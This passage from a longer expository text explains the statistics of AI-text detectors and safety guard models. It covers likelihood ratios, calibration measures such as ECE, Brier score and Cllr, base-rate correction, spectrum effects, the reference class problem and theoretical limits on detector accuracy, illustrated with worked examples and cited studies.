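A yes-or-no verdict is easier to audit because it has only one TPR and one FPR, which a university can check on a modest number of texts. Every extra band needs its own measurement. Suppose a vendor tests the four-band detector on 1,000 human texts and finds one in the high band and nine in the medium band. The 95% confidence interval for the high band's rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Even if the vendor knows that 70% of AI texts fall into that band, its LR could range from about 130 to 28,000. At the lower figure and a 5% base rate, a text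 in the high band has an 87% probability of being AI-written, instead of 97%. The merged flag's LR has a much narrower range, from about 50 to 190.

A yes-or-no verdict can also match the available actions. If a safety classifier can only block a request or let it through, a "medium" rating must still lead to one of those two actions. A fixed rule also treats people alike, whereas two teachers who see a score of 62% may respond differently.

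Finally, a coarse result avoids implying precision that the score lacks. Turnitin ran its detector on 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT and found that false positives were more common when it detected less than 20% AI writing. It now shows an asterisk instead of a number for results from 1% to 19%. GPTZero added its confidence levels partly because a percentage such as 79% can be hard to interpret on its own. More levels may not make a verdict more accurate. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) had AI judges rate statements on five levels. On one measure, its scores had a correlation of 0.667 with human ratings, compared with 0.676 for an existing system that used yes-or-no verdicts.

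A graded report can still support a yes-or-no decision. A university can discipline students only when the detector reports "high", and that rule is as easy to audit as one based on flags. A teacher can still use "medium" as a reason to ask for drafts. Even a classifier that can only block or allow may gain from a middle band if it can pass uncertain cases to a slower and better model, as Google's probes do. When Turnitin considered hiding low percentages in 2023, teachers objected that this would take away information and their chance to use academic judgment. Turnitin at first kept the numbers and added an asterisk as a warning.

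This reply is convincing for bands that a vendor has measured properly, but it doesn't justify showing a percentage whose meaning nobody has tested. Merging neighbouring scores that are untested in this way loses little that a user could rely on. Turnitin's asterisk is a reasonable compromise because it still distinguishes these documents from those with 0%, but a false positive rate for that band would be more useful.

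GPTZero publishes separate accuracy rates for human and AI articles only at its highest confidence level. According to its help page *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, it classifies 99.1% of human articles and 98.4% of AI articles correctly at that level. If human and AI articles reach that level equally often, an "AI" verdict has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 110, so at a 5% base rate, a text with that verdict has an 85% chance of being AI-written. For "moderately confident" results, the page gives only an error rate of around 10%. If that is the share of "AI" verdicts that are wrong when half the texts are AI-written, the LR is 9, and the chance at a 5% base rate is only 32%.

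Graded scores also let users combine a detector with other evidence, as the NeurIPS chairs did when they set different Pangram thresholds for different papers. With only a yes-or-no verdict based on a single threshold, they would have had to apply the same standard to every paper.

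## When a score can be read as a probability

An instructor runs an essay through a detector, which returns "98% AI-generated". Schnell uses this example to ask what such a number measures. It could be any of the following:

- **A probability.** Of every 100 essays with this score, 98 are AI-written.
- **A transformed score.** The tool has squeezed an internal number into the range from 0 to 100, and only the order of the results means anything.
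- **A percentile.** The essay scores higher than 98% of some reference collection. If that collection is human writing, about 2% of human texts score at least as high, which is a false positive rate.
- **A share.** The tool rates 98% of the sentences as AI-like.

Most readers will assume that a score shown as a percentage is a probability. Whether they are right depends on how the scores compare with the correct labels on a set of test texts.

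### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the texts it scores at 0.7, 70% are AI-written, and the same holds for every other score. Few texts have exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's average score with its share of AI-written texts. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

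ECE = sum over bins of (texts in bin / all texts) × |average score − share AI-written|

Here is an invented test on 1,000 texts, half of them AI-written.

| Average score in bin | Texts | AI-written | Share AI-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.08, or 0.084. This detector is overconfident, because its scores are closer to 0 and 1 than the evidence justifies. A score of 0.98 implies that one accusation in 50 would be false, but one in ten actually is.

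Many studies calculate the ECE from a tool's confidence in its verdict. They treat a score of 0.02 as 98% confidence that a person wrote the text, then compare confidence with the share of verdicts that are right. In this example, the ECE is again 0.084.

The ECE depends partly on the choice of bins. *ProbGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model to estimate the risk of a response from its opening, uses ten bins of equal width. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. In a small test, chance variation also adds to the gaps.

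Calibration is also a property of a collection of scores. Brümmer (2010), in *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech*, points out that a detector can be well calibrated on one database and badly calibrated on another. For a single AI-written text, the best possible score is the highest one. We can check whether 98% of the essays that scored 98% were AI-written, but not whether 98% was the right score for one student's essay.

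### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts will usually be miscalibrated in a class where AI writing is rare. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how to correct it. The odds implied by a calibrated score are the text's likelihood ratio (LR) multiplied by the base-rate odds in the calibration set. Dividing by those base-rate odds recovers the LR, and multiplying by the odds in the new population gives

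new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If a detector's scores are calibrated on an even mix of human and AI text, a score of 0.98 means the odds that a text is AI-written are 49 to 1. Where only 2% of texts are AI-written, the base-rate odds are 1/49 instead of 1. The same score then gives odds of 49 × 1/49 = 1, or a 50% chance that the text is AI-written.

| Score calibrated on an even mix | 2% AI-written | 10% AI-written | 80% AI-written |
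|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.98 | 50% | 84% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 99.1% | 99.97% |

*Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) expresses the same relation in logarithms, where the log odds after seeing the evidence equal the log LR plus the log of the base-rate odds. Changing the base rate therefore shifts every text's log odds by the same amount and leaves the texts in the same order.

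The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. The scores of AI-written texts must have the same distribution as in the calibration set, and so must the scores of human-written texts. New genres, writers or models can break this assumption, as the next section discusses. The user also has to know the base rate of the calibration set, which can't be worked out from a percentage alone.

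A vendor can avoid the second problem by reporting an LR for each band of scores or each text and leaving the base rate to the user, as Szolovits recommended for break-in alarms. *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* (Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and colleagues, 2018) describes the same division in criminal courts, where a forensic examiner reports an LR and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds.

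### What reliability means for degrees of belief

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people. A way of forming yes-or-no beliefs is reliable when a large share of the beliefs it produces are true. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, asks what should replace that share as the measure of reliability when a person can be 60% or 95% sure.

One way to score probability estimates is by their average distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1, a false one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Using the plain distance rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim expects a distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 by stating 0.7, but only 0.30 by stating 1. The Brier score, proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, squares the distance, so the same person expects a score of 0.21 by stating 0.7 and 0.30 by stating 1. The Brier score is a proper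 scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe.

Dunn argues that closeness to the truth is still the wrong measure of reliability, even with the Brier score. Imagine three birdwatchers:

- One sees a blue patch in a tree and becomes 95% sure that it is a blue jay. Such patches are jays 95% of the time.
- Another sees a red patch and becomes 70% sure that it is a cardinal. Berries are red too, and such patches are cardinals 70% of the time.
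- A timid one sees the same blue patches as the first but is only ever 60% sure of a jay.

Their average Brier scores are 0.0475, 0.21 and 0.17. Lower is better, so the timid birdwatcher scores better than the cardinal-watcher, even though, of the two, only the timid birdwatcher could have chosen a better number given the evidence. Dunn argues that every rule that rewards closeness to the truth has this bias against middling probabilities, because it gives the best scores to people with easy questions.

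For yes-or-no beliefs, being close to the truth and matching the frequencies go together, but degrees of belief can do one without the other. Dunn holds that reliability should follow the frequencies, which makes reliability the same thing as calibration. The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed judging a habit of thought by how close the confidence it produces is to the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth. By this standard, the jay-watcher and the cardinal-watcher are both perfectly reliable, and the timid watcher is not.

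Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, had rejected this view in 1986. He pointed out that if 70% of a person's opinions are true, that person could become perfectly calibrated by holding every one of them with 70% confidence. Dunn replies that reliability also depends on the opinions the person would form in similar circumstances. If a professor lies to every other student who asks a question, asking the professor is not a reliable method, even for a student who has happened to get a true answer every time. Similarly, if 70% of a person's opinions are true only because of which opinions they happen to hold today, their confidence won't keep matching the share that are true.

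This condition makes sense for detectors too. A tool's calibration on one test set could be a coincidence, like the student's record, unless someone shows that it also holds on new texts.

### Calibration without discrimination

Dunn's reply doesn't address a forecaster who always states a stable base rate. If 2% of essays are AI-written every year, a detector that reports 0.02 for every essay is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it can't distinguish AI-written essays from human-written ones.

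Dunn accepts that such a forecaster is reliable but says that it lacks a different virtue. Take two ways of diagnosing a broken finger. One gives every patient with swelling a 70% chance of a break. The other also asks about pain, and gives 90% to patients with a lot of it and 50% to the rest. Both can be perfectly calibrated, and any doctor would prefer the second. The Brier score captures this preference because it is the sum of two parts:

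calibration part = average of (share true − stated probability)²

refinement part = average of share true × (1 − share true)

Each share is calculated among cases with the same stated probability. The calibration part is zero for both diagnoses, while the refinement part is 0.21 for the first and 0.17 for the second. Dunn uses only the calibration part to measure reliability, but someone choosing a detector needs both parts.

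The log score is another proper scoring rule that rewards both. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the tool gave to the true outcome, so lower is again better. The table applies these measures to a detector with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 2%, in a population where 2% of essays are AI-written. The detector reports 0.98 for a flagged essay and 0.02 for any other, which would be perfectly calibrated if half the essays were AI-written.

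| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.141 |
| Detector, uncorrected | 0.98 | 0.038 | 0.0196 | 0.141 |
| Detector, corrected for the base rate | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0102 | 0.044 |

The corrected and uncorrected detectors have the same AUROC, because the correction doesn't change the order of the essays. ECE can't distinguish the corrected detector from the useless forecaster. It is also low for the uncorrected detector, although half of the essays scored at 0.98 are human-written. Only about 4% of essays receive that score, so the large error on them hardly affects the average. By the Brier and log scores, the uncorrected probabilities, taken at face value, are no better than always predicting the base rate.

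### Why confident errors count more in the log score

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a detector gives a human-written essay a 99.9% chance of being AI-written, the Brier score for that essay is 0.998 and the log score is about 10. Raising the probability to 99.9999% leaves the Brier score at almost 1 but doubles the log score to about 20. A detector that gives the essay a 100% chance of being AI-written gets an infinite log score.

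Brümmer prefers the log score because its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. A user who believes a probability of 100% will act on it no matter how terrible a mistake would be. Some proper scoring rules punish confident errors even more severely, but Brümmer advises against them as a default because a test set contains few such errors, and those few would affect the result too much.

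The log score isn't the best rule for every purpose. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* used several rules to calibrate a speaker recogniser, software that judges whether two recordings have the same speaker. False alarms had to be very rare, so only high thresholds mattered. Two rules that emphasise high thresholds, including the Brier score, gave better results than the log score. A rule with harsher penalties for extreme errors did very badly. A university that acts only on very strong evidence is in a similar position.

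### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Speaker recognition also supplied a version of the log score for tools that report LRs, called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. For an AI-text detector it is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over AI-written texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over human-written texts]

A perfect detector gives AI-written texts an infinite likelihood ratio (LR) and human-written ones an LR of 0, so its log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) is 0. A useless detector that always reports an LR of 1 has a Cllr of 1. If the Cllr is above 1, users would do better to ignore the detector.

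Detector A from the earlier sections, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, has a Cllr of 0.29 if it reports its true LRs of 19 and 1/19. If it reported LRs of 1,000 and 1/1,000 for the same verdicts, its Cllr would be 0.50. With LRs of one million and one millionth, its Cllr would be about 1, as bad as having no detector, although its verdicts would still be right 95% of the time.

The formula covers a range of base rates because each LR can be combined with any of them. Suppose there are users with every possible base rate, and all of them consider a miss and a false positive equally bad. Each user acts on a text if its LR multiplied by the user's base-rate odds is above 1, so users whose base-rate odds are below 1/LR will miss an AI-written text with that LR. If the users are spaced evenly by log odds, adding up their misses, each weighted by the user's base rate, gives the log(1 + 1/LR)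 term in the formula. The other term adds up the false positives in the same way. Brümmer shows that fixing the base rate at 50% and averaging over all ratios of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false positive gives the same measure.

This breadth is a drawback for a user with one purpose. Detector B, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%, has a Cllr of 0.61, which is much worse than A's. But B is the better choice for the university described earlier, which must be 99% sure before it disciplines anyone.

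Cllr can also show how much of the loss comes from poor calibration. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. An algorithm uses the true labels to find the best possible LRs that keep the texts in their original order. The Cllr of those LRs is the loss from poor discrimination, and the rest of the original Cllr is the loss from poor calibration. For detector A with its LRs overstated at 1,000, the discrimination loss is 0.29 and the calibration loss is 0.21. Recalibration could remove the 0.21, but reducing the 0.29 would require a better detector.

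It is hard to say what counts as a good Cllr between 0 and 1. Van Lierop and colleagues found 80 forensic publications that reported Cllr. The values for speaker recognition ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98, and one for face comparison was 1.66, which is worse than that of a system that provides no information. The publications used such different datasets that no clear standard emerged.

### How well calibrated guard models are

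*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Each model decided whether to flag an item, and the probability it assigned to that decision was taken as its confidence. The last column shows each model's error rate on all the items, then on the half it keeps when the lower-confidence half goes to human reviewers.

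| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE on harmful items | ECE on benign items | Error rate before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 32%, 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 17%, 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 21%, 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 26%, 12% |
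| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 46%, 33% |

An operator who chose a moderator by ECE alone would pick OLMo, which has the lowest ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items. OLMo's confidence also poorly predicts which of its verdicts are wrong, so human review helps it less than it helps any other model.

Llama-3.1-8B was about 90% confident on average but right on only 54% of items. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, a difference that comes mostly from the fact that it flagged nearly everything as harmful. Even a perfectly calibrated moderator can show such a difference. Suppose it labels ten items harmful with 80% confidence and eight of them are. Its overall ECE is zero, but its ECE is 0.2 on the eight harmful items, which it labeled correctly, and 0.8 on the two benign ones it mislabeled.

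The separate figures are more useful for predicting a moderator's overall ECE, which approaches its ECE on benign items as harmful items become rarer. On traffic that was almost entirely benign but otherwise like Hu's items, Llama's overall ECE would be near 0.73 and OLMo's near 0.06.

Hu also tried temperature scaling, which divides every log odds by a constant fitted on labelled items. All the models were overconfident, and the best constants ran from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Dividing by 9 turns a probability of 0.98 into 0.61. The scaling cut the models' ECEs by factors of 2.8 to 6, although Llama's was still 0.118. Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%, so every verdict stays the same. An operator who fits a temperature on balanced items still has to correct for the base rate in real traffic, because that correction adds a constant to the log odds instead of dividing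 them.

The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was better calibrated than the probabilities, but the probabilities were better at identifying which verdicts were wrong. Stated confidence is therefore preferable when the score will be read as a probability, and the probabilities are preferable for choosing which verdicts to send to a reviewer.

Four dedicated guard models had expected calibration errors between 0.076 and 0.178 on six of the benchmarks, compared with an average of 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The two best, Aegis and WildGuard, each had training data that overlapped with one benchmark. With the overlapping tests excluded, the guard models still averaged 0.13.

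*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that estimates an LR directly. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the text's words and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming that the text is unsafe and then assuming that it is safe. The difference between the two log probabilities is an estimated log LR, which the model converts into a probability.

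Its average ECE across seven datasets was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard model. The table includes three other guards. The log scores use natural logarithms, and the last column covers a dataset of harmless prompts that look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log score | ECE on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
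| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 | 0.151 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.075 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 | 0.238 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 | 0.235 |

Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is much better than that, but its log score is much worse, probably because it made some of its mistakes with near-total confidence. An ordinary ECE does not reveal this problem.

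Lek and colleagues therefore also measured overconfident errors, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard had both a low rate of these errors and a low ECE. Qwen3Guard had a substantially higher rate, although it was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. The measure is useful to an operator who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, because the reviewers would never see the confident errors. It needs to be read alongside a measure of discrimination, because a guard that never exceeded 90% confidence would have a rate of zero.

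LLaDA-Guard's advantage holds on average across datasets, but not on every one. On the harmless prompts, both Llama Guard models were better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard ran in its strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe and so probably raised its error on those prompts.

LLaDA-Guard's probabilities also hold only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common, as they were in its training data. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a request with a reported 98% probability of being unsafe has an actual probability of about 5%.

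## Why reliability depends on the population of inputs

A detector's TPR and FPR stay the same across settings only if it errs equally often on every kind of text, or if every setting has the same mix of texts. Correcting a score only for a new base rate is valid only under one of these conditions. A vendor could then measure the error rates once, and each university would only have to estimate how many of its own students use AI.

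### Error rates as weighted averages

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays by most writers, but 10% of essays by people whose prose is unusually predictable. Its overall FPR is the average of these two rates, weighted by each group's share of the human-written essays. If predictable writers produce a tenth of those essays, the FPR is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

If a detector wrongly flags 10% of essays by one group of writers and 0.5% of essays by everyone else, its overall false positive rate in a class where that group writes 80% of the human-written essays is 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.1%. The table assumes a true positive rate of 90% throughout.

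| Share of predictable writers | FPR | LR of a flag | PPV at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 180 | 95% |
| 10% | 1.45% | 62 | 87% |
| 80% | 8.1% | 11 | 55% |
| 100% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

The software is the same in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise an FPR of 1.45%, but a teacher whose class is mostly predictable writers would see more than five times as many false flags per honest essay. Even when predictable writers produce a tenth of the human-written essays, they receive 69% of the false flags.

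The TPR is also an average, over the AI-written texts. A detector that catches 98% of essays from one language model and 58% from another has a TPR of 90% if the first model writes four fifths of the AI essays. If students come to use the two models equally, the TPR falls to 78%.

### Three ways a setting can change

Sometimes only the base rate changes. For example, if a university bans chatbots and every type of writer gives up AI at the same rate, the share of AI-written essays might fall from 20% to 10% while the TPR, FPR and LR stay the same. A user then only needs to correct for the new base rate.

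People rarely change their habits so evenly. In the population where a tenth of the honest writers are predictable, the base rate goes up if half of the predictable ones start using AI. But predictable essays then make up a smaller share of the remaining human-written ones, so the FPR falls from 1.45% to 1.0% and the LR rises from 62 to 90.

The inputs within a class can also change while the base rate stays the same, as when a course admits students who write more predictably or students switch to a new language model. The FPR changes in the first case and the TPR in the second, and the LR usually changes with them. The LR of a flag stays the same only if both rates change by the same factor. For example, if a detector's TPR rises from 40% to 80% and its FPR from 2% to 4%, the LR of a flag remains 20, but the LR of a negative verdict falls from 0.61 to 0.21. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A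 methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, therefore call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients a spectrum effect, and speak of spectrum bias only when the LRs differ as well. In their data on 1,781 women who had cervical smears, age affected the smear's error rates but not its LRs.

Finally, the definition of a positive can change. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, AI wrote 100, AI polished 200 and people wrote 700 unaided. A detector flags 90 of the AI-written essays, 100 of the polished ones and 7 of the unaided ones.

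| Rule for polished essays | Base rate | TPR | FPR | LR of a flag | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They count as human | 10% | 90% | 11.9% | 7.6 | 46% |
| They count as AI | 30% | 63% | 1% | 63 | 96% |

Both rows describe the same 197 flags on the same essays. Converting one row into the other requires knowing how the detector treats polished essays, so a published error rate is of little use to a university with a different rule.

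### Disputes over what counts as AI text

Researchers don't agree on what counts as AI-generated text. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compare definitions from several surveys. One covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include an essay with AI-corrected grammar. Another covers only content that a language model generates. Geng and Poibeau add that detectors usually learn from responses to simple, direct prompts, and that these responses are a small part of what language models can write.

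Schnell argues that there is no single boundary between AI and human writing. One writer might take an outline from AI and write every sentence, while another supplies the argument, gets a draft from AI and then rebuilds every paragraph. Who had the ideas, who planned the structure and who chose the words are separate questions, and a reasonable policy could depend on any of them. In a dataset labelled "AI" and "human", some rule has reduced each text's history to one of those words. A detector can reproduce the labels almost perfectly even if that rule has little to do with what the detector's user wants to know.

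Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much detectors' false positive rates (FPRs) depend on the definition of AI text. They had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every edit and every request to a language model, and kept 362 texts, about three quarters of them written with AI help. These records let them label the same texts under several definitions. Under one, a sentence counted as AI if at least half of it came from the model, and GPTZero's FPR was 18% and Pangram's 34%. Under another, AI sentences were acceptable if the writer had asked only for polishing, and the FPRs were 54% and 60%. Detectors that receive only the finished text can't directly check what the writer asked for. Both sets of figures are far above those for wholly human documents, partly because the texts mix human and AI sentences closely. GPTZero's are also inflated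 because Dycke and colleagues counted as errors the sentences it declined to classify.

Definitions also differ in how much AI text makes a document AI-written. Two of the datasets that Dycke and colleagues examined label every document as AI, including some with no AI-written words left. When they raised the required share of AI text from 10% to 50%, the F1 score of a simple detector changed by at least 0.07 on each of six datasets, and by up to 0.8 on one.

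### What medicine has found

The sensitivity and specificity of a medical test often vary with how common the disease is, although by definition they shouldn't and doctors have long learned that they don't. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of medical tests, grouped into 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds that a test caught the disease were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. For a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 10% where the disease is rare, these ratios imply a sensitivity of 85% and an FPR of 19% where it is common, so the LR of a positive result falls from 8 to 4.5.

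*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains one reason a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between populations. Many diseases, such as diabetes, are matters of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when blood sugar passes a cut-off, and tests err most on people near that cut-off. In a population with higher blood sugar overall, more people have diabetes, and a larger share of them are far above the cut-off, so sensitivity rises. Specificity falls because a larger share of the people without diabetes are just below the cut-off.

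Their invented example concerns a test for bacterial infection. One study compares patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another tests the general population and finds 72% and 92%. For a family doctor, 10% of whose patients have the infection, the first study implies a PPV of 78% and the second a PPV of 50%. Many tests of AI-text detectors resemble the first study, because they compare unedited chatbot output with text written without any AI help and leave out everything in between.

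Wrong labels can also make a detector's measured accuracy correlate with prevalence. Suppose a detector's true TPR is 90% and its true FPR is 10%, but researchers label 5% of the human essays as AI. If 10% of the essays are really AI-written, the detector will seem to catch only 65% of the "AI" essays, because nearly a third of those are human. If half are AI-written, it will seem to catch 86%. *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) simulated 10,000 medical studies for each of several such flaws. When the labels were perfect, prevalence did not correlate with accuracy unless some third factor affected both. When an imperfect reference test decided who was ill, prevalence had a correlation of about 0.86 with estimated sensitivity and between −0.94 and −0.98 with estimated specificity.

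Lu and colleagues conclude that estimates of prevalence and accuracy are linked, and that statistical adjustment can remove the link. This corrects the idea that prevalence itself alters a test. But error rates from one population still can't be assumed to hold in another, because adjusting for a third factor, such as the mix of patients, requires measuring it first. A university whose base rate is far from the one in a vendor's test should suspect that its essays differ in other ways too.

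### One essay, many populations

*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity doesn't specify whether it covers people with the disease in the study, in the country or in the world. Philosophers recognize two versions of this problem.

According to process reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman who looks out of a window and forms the belief that a maple tree is nearby. The process that produced her belief happened only once, and only a type of process can have a success rate. Her process belongs to many types, including seeing, identifying trees by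 their leaves, and identifying trees behind a solid obstruction, since the window is solid. These types differ widely in reliability, so we can't use the theory to judge whether her belief is justified until we specify which type matters.

The other version, the reference class problem, is that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have versions of this problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Many philosophers had thought it was a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency. A teacher therefore can't avoid the problem by relying on personal judgment, because the teacher must still decide which facts about the student to take into account.

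In an invented case, a detector flags a lab report by a chemistry student who writes in a second language. The detector's true positive rate is 90% and the base rate of AI-written text is 10% in every population.

| Population | Human-written texts tested | Falsely flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All student work | 10,000 | 145 (1.45%) | 87% |
| Work by second-language writers | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50% |
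| Lab reports by second-language chemistry students | 12 | 2 (17%) | 38% |
| This student's earlier reports | 3 | 0 | unknown |

Using the broadest population treats everyone alike, but the disciplinary panel then hears that the student is 87% likely to have used AI, when the figure for second-language writers is 50%.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Here that would be all second-language writers, because 12 lab reports are too few. The 95% confidence interval for the FPR on those reports runs from 2% to 48%, which puts the PPV anywhere from 17% to 83%. The student's three clean reports are even less informative, since they are compatible with an FPR as high as 63%. Narrowing the class until it contains only the flagged report would make the error rate either 0% or 100%, depending on the fact in dispute. *The Specific Evidence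 Rule* makes the related objection that a class with one member is no longer general and so can't serve as a reference class.

Some reliabilists hoped to use science to identify the right type of process. For a detector, this would mean grouping texts by what causes its errors, such as predictable wording, instead of by the writer's first language. A second-language writer with an unusual style would then get a lower false positive rate than the average for second-language writers. Conee and Feldman object that every process belongs to many scientific kinds. Texts also belong to many groups, since they can be short or long and technical or personal.

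Another proposal lets the choice depend on context. Conee and Feldman also reject this, and call the prospects for any solution "worse than bleak". But a university doesn't need a theory of justified belief. A purchasing committee can reasonably compare detectors on all student work, while a disciplinary panel looks at populations that resemble the accused student. The panel can also check whether its decision depends on which population it uses. If it requires 99% certainty, every PPV in the table is too low, so the panel doesn't need to settle which population is right.

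*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for an institution that makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual. Even if a vendor made its error rates accurate for every large group it could identify, the accused student would still belong to several of those groups, each with its own error rate.

*The Specific Evidence Rule* proposes requiring evidence specific to the individual, such as a student's drafts or an oral examination. Such evidence also has error rates, since a nervous student may explain honest work badly. But an examiner can follow up a weak answer with another question, while a detector, as Schnell notes, is limited to the finished essay.

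### The ceiling on any detector

Even when the population of inputs is fixed, a detector's lowest possible error rate depends on how much human and AI writing differ. Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that AI produces a text in the set and the probability that a person does. It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

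Imagine that every essay is personal, neutral or formulaic, in these invented proportions:

| | Personal | Neutral | Formulaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| AI essays | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Smaller of the two | 5% | 25% | 10% |

If half of all essays are AI-written, the best rule assigns each kind of essay to its likelier source. It flags only formulaic essays, for a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, and its average error is (30% + 10%) / 2, or 20%. The errors come from the smaller proportion in each column. These add up to 40%, which is the overlap between the sources, and the total variation distance is the other 60%. In general,

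least average error = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

The distance is also the maximum possible value of Youden's J, the TPR minus the FPR. This limit holds at any base rate, but the formula for the average error assumes equal base rates.

The ceiling applies to a given amount of text. If the detector could classify three independent essays by the same author and use the majority result, its TPR would rise to 78% and its FPR would fall to 3%. But a predictable writer's essays aren't independent, because false flags tend to cluster on the same writers.

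Nobody can calculate the distance for real writing, and Schnell doubts that human writing has a single distribution to compare with AI's. Children, novelists and scientists write differently, and so do language models under different prompts. But measured results set a lower limit on the distance. If a detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 0.5%, the distance between the human and AI texts it was tested on was at least about 0.985.

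### A bound for mixed populations

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the same mathematics to a university, where each student has a different style and the assessor doesn't know it. Take a student whose writing is within a distance d of AI output. The detector's flag rate on AI text can exceed its flag rate on this student by at most d, so this student's FPR is at least the TPR minus d. Every other student's FPR is at least zero. Averaging over all students gives

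average FPR ≥ share of AI-like writers × (TPR − d)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI output. Any detector with a TPR of 80% then has an average FPR of at least 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%, which means about 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one honest essay. If a university instead requires an FPR of at most 1% for every student, and even one student is within 0.05 of AI output, no detector can have a TPR above 6%.

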